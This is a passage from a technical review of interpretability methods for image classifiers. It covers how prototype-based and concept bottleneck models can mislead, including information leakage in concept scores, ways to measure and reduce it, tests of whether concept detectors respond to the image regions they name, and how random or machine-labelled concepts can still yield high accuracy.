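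Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). They found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. The explanations could still be convincing, and participants accepted 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions as correct.

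In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) objected that fine-grained ratings are unreliable and that the rectangles drawn around patches can mislead people. They outlined the exact regions instead and asked simpler questions. Participants judged whether a prototype marked a sensible part of the object and whether the matched region showed the same thing. In a third task, participants saw the ten strongest matches, with class numbers and relative scores, and guessed the model's prediction.

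| Model | Sensible prototypes | Matches that looked similar | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes made sense to participants on their own, but fewer than half of its matches did. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since participants compared two matches at a time and may sometimes have picked only the better one. People could still predict ProtoPNet's and TesNet's decisions, because they could add up the scores without agreeing with them. The guessing task also left out images for which the ten strongest prototypes didn't reproduce the model's decision, and for ProtoPool they reproduced it only 12% of the time.

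The difference between human and learned similarity persists in newer models. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) produced a bird classifier that reached 85% accuracy with prototypes taken from pictures of cars. Elhadri and colleagues' survey still lists the difference as unresolved. It describes partial remedies, such as showing several patches for each prototype so readers can see what they have in common, or reporting separately how much colour mattered.

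In another approach, users help repair the prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users look at the patches that belong to one prototype and say whether they show a single concept. If the prototype mixes two concepts, users sort the patches into groups, the method splits the prototype, and users judge whether the new prototypes are more consistent.

With PGCM's concept labels, a reader no longer has to guess what a prototype stands for. But checking the table only confirms that each stored picture has the right labels. The model can still match a new photograph to the wrong picture and give it labels that are correct for that picture but wrong for the photograph. Training may even encourage matches that don't look alike, because it rewards the model for selecting a prototype with the right concepts as well as one with a similar appearance. Davoodi and colleagues' question,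 whether two regions show the same thing, would be a good test of these matches, but it would have to cover new photographs as well as the table.

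## When concept scores carry information their names do not mention

A concept score can correctly indicate its concept and still carry other information. Suppose all birds of species A and B have red wings, and a model scores "wing is red" at 0.71 for every bird of species A and 0.73 for every bird of species B. Every score is correct because it is above 0.5, but the second decimal place also identifies the species. Leakage is information in the scores that helps predict the label but isn't part of the named concepts.

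### Why training leaves room for leakage

Suppose this is the model's only concept and the two species are equally common. Birds of both species always have red wings, so a model that scores every wing at 0.72 can only guess the species, and its average answer loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If the model instead scores A's wings at 0.71 and B's at 0.73, the label predictor can subtract 0.72 and multiply by 200. The result is −2 for A's birds and 2 for B's, which gives the correct species a probability of 0.88 and cuts the answer loss to 0.127. The average concept loss rises only from 0.3285 to 0.3286. Joint training minimises the answer loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, so it favours the scores that leak, even with $\lambda$ at 5,000.

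Sequential training doesn't reward the concept predictor for encoding species in its scores, because it learns without the species labels. But the scores still vary with lighting, pose and anything else that makes a red wing easier to recognise, and some of these factors differ between species. The label predictor trains on those scores, so it can learn to use the differences. In independent training, the label predictor trains only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn to link a small difference in score, such as 0.71 versus 0.73, to species.

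Concept scores can even carry information that training does not reward. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) trained a CBM on computer-generated pictures in which an object's orientation was neither a concept nor relevant to the answer. Knowing the concept scores still reduced uncertainty about the orientation by 20.6%.

### Early demonstrations

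*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that Mahinpei and colleagues ran in 2021. A model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so neither concept was present. If the concept scores had carried only the information their names describe, the model should have done no better than chance, but it classified about 69% of the digits correctly. The model was trained sequentially, so the concept predictor had no incentive to encode whether a digit was odd or even.

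To explain this result, Lockhart and colleagues built simpler datasets of points on a plane. One has four clusters, and knowing the concept doesn't help to predict the answer:

| Cluster centre | Concept label | Answer | Score at the centre | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

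The concept separates the upper clusters from the lower ones, so the concept predictor learns to measure height. The scores in the table are the sigmoid of the height. Each cluster has its own range of scores, and each range corresponds to one label. The label predictor predicted the majority label among the three training points with the nearest scores. Its accuracy was 85.6% with soft scores and 49.5% with hard ones. On the digits without 3s and 4s, the accuracies were 67.3% and 50.5%.

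A linear label predictor could reach only about 75% accuracy on the four clusters, because it can split the scores at only one point. The amount of leaked information a model can use therefore also depends on its label predictor.

Hard scores also throw away genuine uncertainty about a concept, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues proposed running the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result to 0 or 1, and averaging. If eight runs out of ten find a red wing, the score is 0.8. On the four clusters, accuracy stayed at chance (49.7%), but averaging without rounding brought the leakage back and raised accuracy to 83.7%. In another dataset, the concept was impossible to determine for every point with one of the two answers, so uncertainty helped predict the answer. The method reached 95.2% accuracy there, compared with 51.9% for ordinary hard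 scores.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, from Havasi and colleagues in 2022, that keeps hard scores but predicts the concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. It also adds a separate channel for information that the named concepts lack.

Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei's group found some leakage even with hard scores, though less of it. With many concepts, the model's mistakes can carry information about the class. For instance, if a model wrongly finds a hooked beak on every bird of species B, the mistake identifies the species.

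### What leakage does to the two explanations

In the red-wing model, a chart that compares the two species with 0.72 as the baseline would show "wing is red" adding 2 to B's lead for one bird and subtracting 2 for the other, even though their wings are equally red. The arithmetic is exact, but the contributions labeled "wing is red" come from whatever the model used to tell the species apart, perhaps the shape of the head.

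*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model learns to encode clues about spread in the tumour-grade score, the chart will show a large contribution from grade, and a doctor may wrongly attribute the recommendation to how aggressive the tumour looks.

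Nearest neighbours have the same problem. Suppose a new bird scores 0.730 on "wing is red", and two training birds score 0.731 and 0.711. The bird at 0.731 is nearer and belongs to species B. A reader shown this bird beside the new one will think they were matched because both have red wings, although the bird at 0.711 has red wings too. This happened in Lockhart and colleagues' digit test, where the label predictor was a vote among neighbours. The neighbours tended to agree on odd or even although none of the digits had either concept. In SurvCBM, the unrestrained level of each concept's logits could make patients neighbours in the same way.

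A reader can check whether concept scores carry extra information by counting the training cases that share all of the new case's hard concept values. If 500 cases share them and the explanation shows three of them, the named concepts can't explain why those three were chosen.

### How researchers measure leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, because scores of 0.71 and 0.73 count as equally correct. Current measures of leakage come from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is our uncertainty about the label $y$ before we know anything, and $H(y\mid c)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the true concepts $c$. Mutual information, $I$, is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

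Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as what the predicted scores $\hat c$ reveal about the label beyond the true concepts:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c)$$

Leakage can be estimated with two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that also receives the scores. The estimate is the first classifier's average loss minus the second's. For the red wings it is 0.693 − 0.127 = 0.566, which equals the amount by which leaking reduced the training loss. The estimate depends on the classifier, since a more confident second classifier that gave the right species a probability of 0.99 would raise it to 0.683.

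Makonnen and colleagues tested this leakage measure on artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage. The estimates generally fell as the built-in leakage fell. Estimates from XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, followed it most closely, while those from random forests were often negative, which a true amount of information can't be. In joint CBMs trained on artificial data, leakage also fell as $\lambda$ rose. They haven't tested the measure on real data.

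Parisini and colleagues use two scores, each of which compares a predicted concept with its true label. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) asks how much more the prediction reveals about the answer:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

A true "red wing" label reveals nothing about the species in our example, and the score removes 0.566 of the 0.693 units of uncertainty, so the CTL is 0.82. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true labels do:

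$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\big)$$

Here $N(a,b)$ is the mutual information between $a$ and $b$ divided by $\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The two groups define leakage differently. If the red-wing score also encodes a hooked beak, and "hooked beak" is also a listed concept, Makonnen and colleagues' measure doesn't count this as leakage, because the true concepts already include the beak. CTL counts it if the beak helps to predict the species. CTL seems the better choice here for a contribution chart, since the chart would attribute the beak's evidence to the wing. But CTL can miss leakage when the concept predictor is poor. It is zero for a score that loses some information about its own concept and gains the same amount of hidden information.

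To test CTL and ICL, Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that performed equally well on ordinary metrics. On one set of generated images, two CBMs trained with different values of $\lambda$ both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true concepts, accuracy was unchanged for one model but fell by 67 points for the other, which means theVSecond model had relied on something other than the concepts. CTL and ICL were both higher for that model. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, and was 0.72 for the CUB birds. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlation was 0.44 on the birds and −0.06 on the skin lesions. This measure also gave substantial values for independently trained models with hard scores, which don't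 leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage comes from a flaw in the definition of a CBM. Training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the score from containing other information. In the worst case, one score could encode the whole image and still meet that requirement.

In one experiment on the MPI3D image dataset, the concepts were deliberately chosen to reveal little about the answer. An ordinary CBM predicted all the concepts correctly and got 99.9% of the answers right. Two models that pass on only hard concept values got 24.2%. So about three quarters of the CBM's correct answers depended on information that its concept names don't mention.

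### What makes a model leak more

Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs under different conditions and found several causes:

- **Too little weight on the concepts.** Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero. With very large values, some models stopped learning the task or began to leak more again.
- **Scores with too much room.** Models that pass on logits leaked more than models that pass on probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ helped them less.
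- **Missing concepts.** When the researchers removed some of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear layer had to fit a task that isn't linear.

The last cause matters for contributions because people choose linear layers to make them readable. Suppose the answer is "yes" for birds that have a red wing or a striped breast but not both. No weighted sum of two zeros and ones can express this rule, but a jointly trained concept predictor can bend its scores until one does:

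| Red wing | Striped breast | Red-wing score | Striped-breast score | Sum | Answer if the sum must exceed 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.39 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.39 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | No |
| No | No | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | No |

Every concept score is on the correct side of 0.5. But a red wing scores 0.99 on a bird with a plain breast and 0.55 on one with a striped breast, so the wing score partly depends on the breast pattern.

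One of Parisini and colleagues' three datasets is weaker evidence for this cause than it looks. They report that a linear layer trained on the true concepts got only 68.7% of the answers right on their altered three-concept task. But a linear layer can represent the rule they print, because the answer is "yes" exactly when $c_1+c_2+2c_3$ is at least 3. Either the formula contains a misprint or something else lowered the layer's accuracy.

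CBMs that get their concepts from a language model and CLIP are usually trained sequentially, so Parisini and colleagues expect them to leak as well. Leakage would fit Tapli and colleagues' finding that a list of terms from Roman law worked about as well as random strings for classifying ImageNet pictures.

### What the remedies cost in accuracy

Hard scores are the simplest remedy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), switching a jointly trained CBM from soft to hard scores lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0% on CUB and from 87.6% to 85.3% on AwA2, a set of animal photographs. Predicting the hard concepts one after another, as Havasi and colleagues proposed, was more accurate than the soft model on both datasets, with 76.1% on CUB and 88.4% on AwA2. But hard scores of any kind cannot make up for a missing concept, as the 24.2% on MPI3D shows.

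A model can instead keep its scores soft and be trained with a penalty on extra information. Almudévar and colleagues penalise $I(\hat c_j;x\mid c_j)$, the information a concept's score carries about the image $x$ beyond the true concept. In practice, training pulls the logit towards 3 if the image has the concept and towards −3 if it doesn't, and adds random noise. Our scores of 0.71 and 0.73 correspond to logits of 0.90 and 0.99. The pull moves both towards 3, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 masks a difference of 0.1.

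At its strongest setting, this penalty removed all the measured leakage on MPI3D, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On CUB, the scores reduced uncertainty about the missing concepts by only 3.8% without the penalty. A medium penalty lowered this figure to 2.8% with almost no loss of accuracy, and a strong one lowered it to 2.4% but also lowered accuracy by about four points. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty lowered the figure only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

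Galliamov and colleagues penalise $I(\hat c;x)$, all the information that the scores hold about the image. We can split it into two parts:

$$I(\hat c;x)=I(\hat c;c)+I(\hat c;x\mid c)$$

Only the last part can be leakage. The other part is what the scores reveal about the true concepts, which we want to keep, so this penalty is less precise than the one from Almudévar and colleagues. Yet it raised accuracy on CUB for every type of CBM tested, for example from 70.8% to 72.7% for the soft joint model. Results on AwA2 were mixed.

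It would be surprising if removing leakage made models more accurate, and the evidence that the penalty removes much of it is fairly weak. Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with two related scores. The Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.69 to 2.01 for the soft joint model, but Parisini and colleagues found that the other score tends to be lower when leakage is higher. Galliamov and colleagues also expected the penalised models to contain less information about the image than the plain CBMs, but in some cases they contained more. The penalised models also contained more information about the label, which could itself be a sign of leakage. Computing CTL for these models would help to settle whether the penalty reduces leakage.

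Another option is to give the model separate, unnamed units for the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and added 500 such units. That model reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independently trained CBM with the same 22 concepts reached 47.6%.

| Remedy | Dataset | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
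|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scores, joint training | CUB | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Penalty on information beyond the concept, strong | CUB | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Penalty on information beyond the concept, strong | MPI3D | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Penalty on all information about the image | CUB | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| 500 unnamed units | CUB, 22 concepts | 47.6% | 73.3% |

Only results within the same row can be reliably compared. Galliamov and colleagues report 91.9% for an ordinary network on CUB, while Almudévar and colleagues report 77.4%, so their training setups clearly differ.

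Unnamed units recover the most accuracy when concepts are missing, but they have the same drawback as the hybrid Post-hoc CBM's second route. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* tries to keep unnamed information out of the named part by representing each concept with vectors that are fixed across images, so they can't encode details of a particular image.

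### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in a position paper that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Few real datasets have a complete list of concepts. A model restricted to an incomplete list loses accuracy, which users are unlikely to accept, so the missing information has to reach the label predictor somehow.

The paper calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ must split into a part for the concept, $\bar C_i$, and a remainder, $R_i$. With $C_{-i}$ for all the concepts except $i$, the conditions are

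$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)\qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

The left-hand condition requires the remainders to hold all the information in the image that helps predict the label and is missing from the true concepts. The right-hand condition requires what a concept adds to the prediction to be stored in that concept's own part, where a person can change it. Our red-wing score doesn't qualify because a single number holds both the wing and the species, so overwriting 0.71 with 1 would also erase the species signal. A model with separate units for the wing and the species could qualify.

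To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

This is the answer loss after every concept is replaced with its true value. To keep it low, the model has to use the true concepts correctly and keep the other information it needs in the remainder. The paper proves that minimising this loss maximises the useful information in the remainder if the concepts are already in their own parts. It offers only a hypothesis for why they would end up there, which is that networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

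The paper's main example, the model with 500 unnamed units, recognised the 22 concepts about as well as the independent CBM did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. The 500-unit model trained without the new loss term shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

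These figures show that the label predictor gives its largest weights to much the same concepts, but not how much of a prediction those concepts account for. As in LaBo's charts, hundreds of small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The extra 26 points of accuracy must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. The share of each logit that comes from the unnamed units would be more useful, and easy to calculate because the label predictor is linear.

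The two sides agree on several points. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make a model respond badly to corrections, and doesn't dispute that it may help a model learn shortcuts that fail on new data. Parisini and colleagues accept that some leakage is often unavoidable with soft scores and may be tolerable. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future work add an unnamed variable for the missing information, which is close to what Espinosa Zarlenga recommends.

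Researchers disagree about what to do when the concepts aren't enough for the task. Parisini and colleagues conclude that such a task isn't suited to a concept-based model unless someone can add the missing concepts. Almudévar and colleagues see lower accuracy as a sign that the model has stopped using hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga values a partial explanation of an accurate model more than an equally partial explanation of an inaccurate one.

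They also disagree about what would count as evidence of harm. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that nobody can test whether leakage makes models "uninterpretable" without first defining the word, and relies on concept accuracy, weights and how models respond to corrected concepts. Findings by Parisini and colleagues suggest that the response to corrections can mislead. They found that concept embedding models, which represent each concept with vectors instead of a single number, can respond well to corrections while leaking heavily. On CUB, these models keep almost the same accuracy after losing 90% of their concepts.

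For a list of contributions, it matters most where the leaked information is. If separate units carry it, a chart can show their total contribution in its own bar, labelled "not explained by the concepts". If it is part of the score for "wing is red", the chart includes it in that concept's bar, and the reader can't tell how much of the bar comes from the wing's colour.

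## Whether a concept detector responds to the thing it names

A concept predictor can score "white tail" correctly on a photograph where the tail is hidden. If most white-tailed birds in the training set also have a white breast, the predictor can rely on the breast instead. This shortcut fails on a white-breasted bird with a dark tail, but a test set from the same source may contain few of those. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed test set.

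A concept predictor respects locality if it relies only on the parts of the image that are relevant to the concept. Locality is separate from leakage. A tail score computed from the bird's breast doesn't respond to the tail, even if it carries no extra information about the species.

### How one concept can stand in for another

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound on how well a model can predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose the model already knows some other concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values serve as clues. Each clue occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the images, and when it occurs, it points to the right answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

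$$\epsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With ten clues that are each present in 30% of images and right 95% of the time, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The 0.03 is the chance that none of the clues occurs, and it is correct only if the clues occur independently, which the theorem doesn't state. If all ten always occur together, that chance is 0.7, the same as with one clue.

The bird data make such shortcuts unusually easy, because all photographs of a species share the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these shared labels with crowdworkers' original marks on each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, or about 84% counting only the marks that workers were most certain of. They differ when a leg is hidden, when males and females have different plumage, or when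 a worker made a mistake, such as marking body and tail concepts on a photograph that showed only the bird's head.

A concept predictor whose predictions exactly matched what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% against the shared labels. Koh and colleagues' models scored about 97%. Some of the difference could come from the models correcting careless workers' mistakes, but when a leg is hidden, a model can only predict its colour from something else.

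Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the species from the workers' marks alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 76% to 80% for Koh and colleagues' models. Because the marks are noisy and a good model may detect finer differences than a yes or no can record, 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but the gap is still large.

### Which pixels affect the score

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, to test whether concept detectors respond to the right part of an image (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*). They made maps for jointly and independently trained bird models, using photographs on which both models had predicted the concepts correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three mapping methods highlighted the legs.

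This evidence is a handful of pictures that the reader has to judge by eye. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

Raman and colleagues changed images and measured how much the concept scores moved. They define the local region $L_j(x)$ as the pixels in image $x$ needed to recognise concept $j$. They use three measures, each based on a different change to the image and averaged over the concepts.

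The first measure looks for the most damaging change outside the region. It allows any image $x'$ that matches $x$ inside the region:

$$\max_{x'\,=\,x\ \text{on}\ L_j(x)}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

They call this "locality leakage", though it is unrelated to information about the label. A value of 1 means that changing only irrelevant pixels can move the score from one extreme to the other.

The "locality intervention" measure uses only real images. It looks for the image in the dataset that has the same true value $c_j$ but the most different score:

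$$\max_{x'\ \text{in the data},\ c'_j=c_j}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

"Locality masking" blacks out part of the image. Let $M_i(x)$ be the image with the region of concept $i$ blacked out. A good concept predictor should respond strongly when $i$ is the concept itself and hardly at all when $i$ is a concept somewhere else:

$$\big|g_j(M_i(x))-g_j(x)\big|$$

The initial experiments used computer-generated pictures of triangles and squares, in which the shape on the left doesn't help predict the shape on the right, so a model gains nothing by using the wrong part of the image. Yet in networks of three to seven layers that predicted every concept perfectly, the first measure was at least 0.4, and it was over 0.9 with seven layers. Depth affected the measure more than the number of parameters did. Neither training on deliberately disturbed images nor penalizing large weights solved the problem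 without also reducing accuracy.

The masking results look quite different. The table shows how much concept scores changed for the shapes, CUB's birds and COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Data | Model | Concept's own region masked | Another concept's region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM, seven layers | 0.500 | 0.052 |
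| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The seven-layer model on the shapes scores 1.000, the worst possible, on the first measure, but it passes the masking test easily. People can fool most image networks with carefully chosen pixels, so the first measure shows that irrelevant pixels *can* control a score, not that they usually do. The bird results are more worrying, because covering the tail changes the tail scores about as much as covering another part of the bird does. The models presumably infer the tail's colour from the rest of the plumage.

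Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and similar designs because these had lower values on the first measure. On the birds, however, the concept embedding model's scores barely changed with either mask. Saralajew and colleagues also found that the model's scores hardly changed when they covered the part the scores should have been based on.

More varied training data improved the intervention measure. Training on half of the available combinations of concept values, instead of a quarter, lowered it to 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on both sets of photographs. We shouldn't expect zero on photographs, because even a perfect concept predictor would give a red wing a lower probability in deep shade than in full sun.

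### Birds on shuffled backgrounds

Koh and colleagues ran a more encouraging test in their 2020 paper. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one kind of background for each species in the training set. All the black-billed cuckoos might appear on forest paths, for example. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test set, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops instead.

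The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for both the jointly and the independently trained CBMs and 49.6% for the sequentially trained one. On normal photographs, the ordinary network was the most accurate of the four. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds, and the background is a poor clue to them even when it is a perfect clue to the species.

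The concept predictors still made more errors on the pasted images, getting about 7% of concepts wrong compared with about 3% on normal photographs, or roughly eight wrong concepts per bird instead of four. Part of that increase may be because the pasted images are simply harder.

These results are consistent with the masking tests. Sharing concepts between species weakens the link between a concept and the background, but not the link between a bird's tail and its breast, which appear together in every habitat. Koh and colleagues also warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes, so we can't assume other CBMs would have it.

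### Why meaningless concepts can work

In the extreme case, the scores correspond to no concept at all. Schmalwasser and colleagues still reached competitive accuracy with random weights in the concept layer.

Suppose a network describes each bird with three features, and the third always equals the sum of the other two. One bird has the features (3, 1, 4). We make up two random concepts and call them "red head" and "striped breast":

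- "Red head" is the first feature minus the second plus the third, which is 6 for this bird.
- "Striped breast" is twice the first feature plus the second, which is 7.

Half the "red head" score is the first feature, 3. The "striped breast" score minus the "red head" score is the second feature, 1. The third is their sum, so nothing has been lost. If the original network computed a class score by adding the second and third features, which gives 5, a linear label predictor can do the same with weights of −1.5 and 2:

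$$-1.5\times6+2\times7=5$$

This works for every bird, although neither number has anything to do with heads or breasts.

In general, suppose the $d$ features really vary in only $m$ independent directions. We can then write them as $a=Uz$, where $z$ holds $m$ numbers. A random matrix $P$ turns the features into $K$ concept scores, $c=Pa$. If $K$ is at least $m$, the features can almost surely be recovered exactly:

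$$a=U(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes multiplication by $PU$. Two concepts were enough for three features in our example because the features varied in only two directions.

Real features probably lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, to show that enough random scores approximately preserve the distances between all points on the surface. The number of scores needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension $m$, but only with the logarithm of the number of features $d$. A flexible enough label predictor could then approximately recover the features from the scores.

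Their experiments fit this account. They froze random concept layers of increasing size and trained only the label predictor. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of the network without a concept layer, and the error in reconstructing the original features fell. Models with the same number of real concepts, taken from Broden, a language model or a database of common knowledge, were only slightly more accurate.

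### A test with the correct rule

A label predictor that learns from the concept scores can compensate for almost any error in them. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore replaced the predictor with the correct rule that maps concepts to classes. If the scores measure "red", "striped" and "square", this rule should recognise a red striped square.

They used generated pictures of single objects on a white background, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. There are 36 classes, so guessing is right about 3% of the time. The image network had learned from pictures of several objects and stayed frozen. Only the source of the concept labels changed:

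| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned label predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
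| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, as in VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With the correct rule, VLG-CBM is barely better than guessing, although all eight models appear excellent with the learned label predictor alone.

Even concept accuracy is a poor guide to the last column. Each picture has one shape, one colour and one texture, so most of the concepts are absent from it. A concept predictor that rarely marks a concept as present will therefore be right most of the time but useless for telling classes apart. This seems to have happened to VLG-CBM, since Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts. In the second row, by contrast, concept accuracy is only 70% but the correct rule works almost perfectly. Perhaps the concept scores there were too high or too low overall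 but still in the right order.

Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute VLG-CBM's failure to the images, because Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and not from geometric shapes. So we can't use the 4% to judge how well VLG-CBM's concepts would work on real birds.

The row for abstract patterns simulates post-hoc CBMs that learn "striped" from a separate dataset, Broden, and then apply it to birds. The labels are all correct, but the network may represent stripes on fabric differently from stripes on a bird's breast. This is a covariate shift, in which the images change but the concept's meaning stays the same.

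The paper adapts a bound on the damage. It uses a classifier trained to tell the two sets of images apart by their features. If that classifier's error is $\epsilon$, the distance between the sets is about

$$d\approx2(1-2\epsilon)$$

The concept error on the new images is at most the error on the old ones, plus half of $d$, plus terms that the researchers treat as constant or negligible. If the classifier does no better than guessing, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $d$ is zero. If it is wrong 10% of the time, half of $d$ is 0.8, so under the bound, the concept error could rise by 80 percentage points.

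That bound is too loose to predict the actual error, but it ranks datasets well. The distance correlated above 0.9 with the measured drop in concept accuracy on the generated pictures, and above 0.85 in a comparison of Broden with CUB. It also requires no concept labels for the new images, so anyone who borrows concepts from another dataset could compute it before trusting them.

In the table, random labelling errors did far less harm than the patterned errors from CLIP and Grounding DINO. The correct rule still scored 98% when a quarter of the labels had random errors.

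To see why, take a labelling model that tends to report "boat" whenever it sees water. Suppose half the photographs contain water, and the network has a feature that is 1 for those and −1 for the rest. Training on the wrong labels leaves the concept predictor correct only if the average of

$$(\text{given label}-\text{true label})\times\text{feature}$$

is zero for every feature. If the model wrongly adds "boat" to 20% of the photographs, all of them with water, the average is 0.2, and the concept predictor learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. If the same number of mistakes falls equally on photographs with and without water, the average is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

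When a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, in both directions, the best prediction is 0.75 for a concept that is present and 0.25 for one that is absent. The scores move towards 0.5 but stay on the correct side of it, which is probably why the flips did so little harm.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose comparing labelling models by the correlation between label errors and features. This correlation averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. By this standard Grounding DINO would be the best choice, although its model did by far the worst with the correct rule. The differences are small, and the measure doesn't account for the size of the errors. It seems better suited to detecting a problem than to choosing between models. On CUB, the errors of all three also correlated with the network's features.

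### How well vision-language models label concepts

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from foundation models directly with human ones. It gives every method the same list of concepts, so a badly chosen list can't explain the results.

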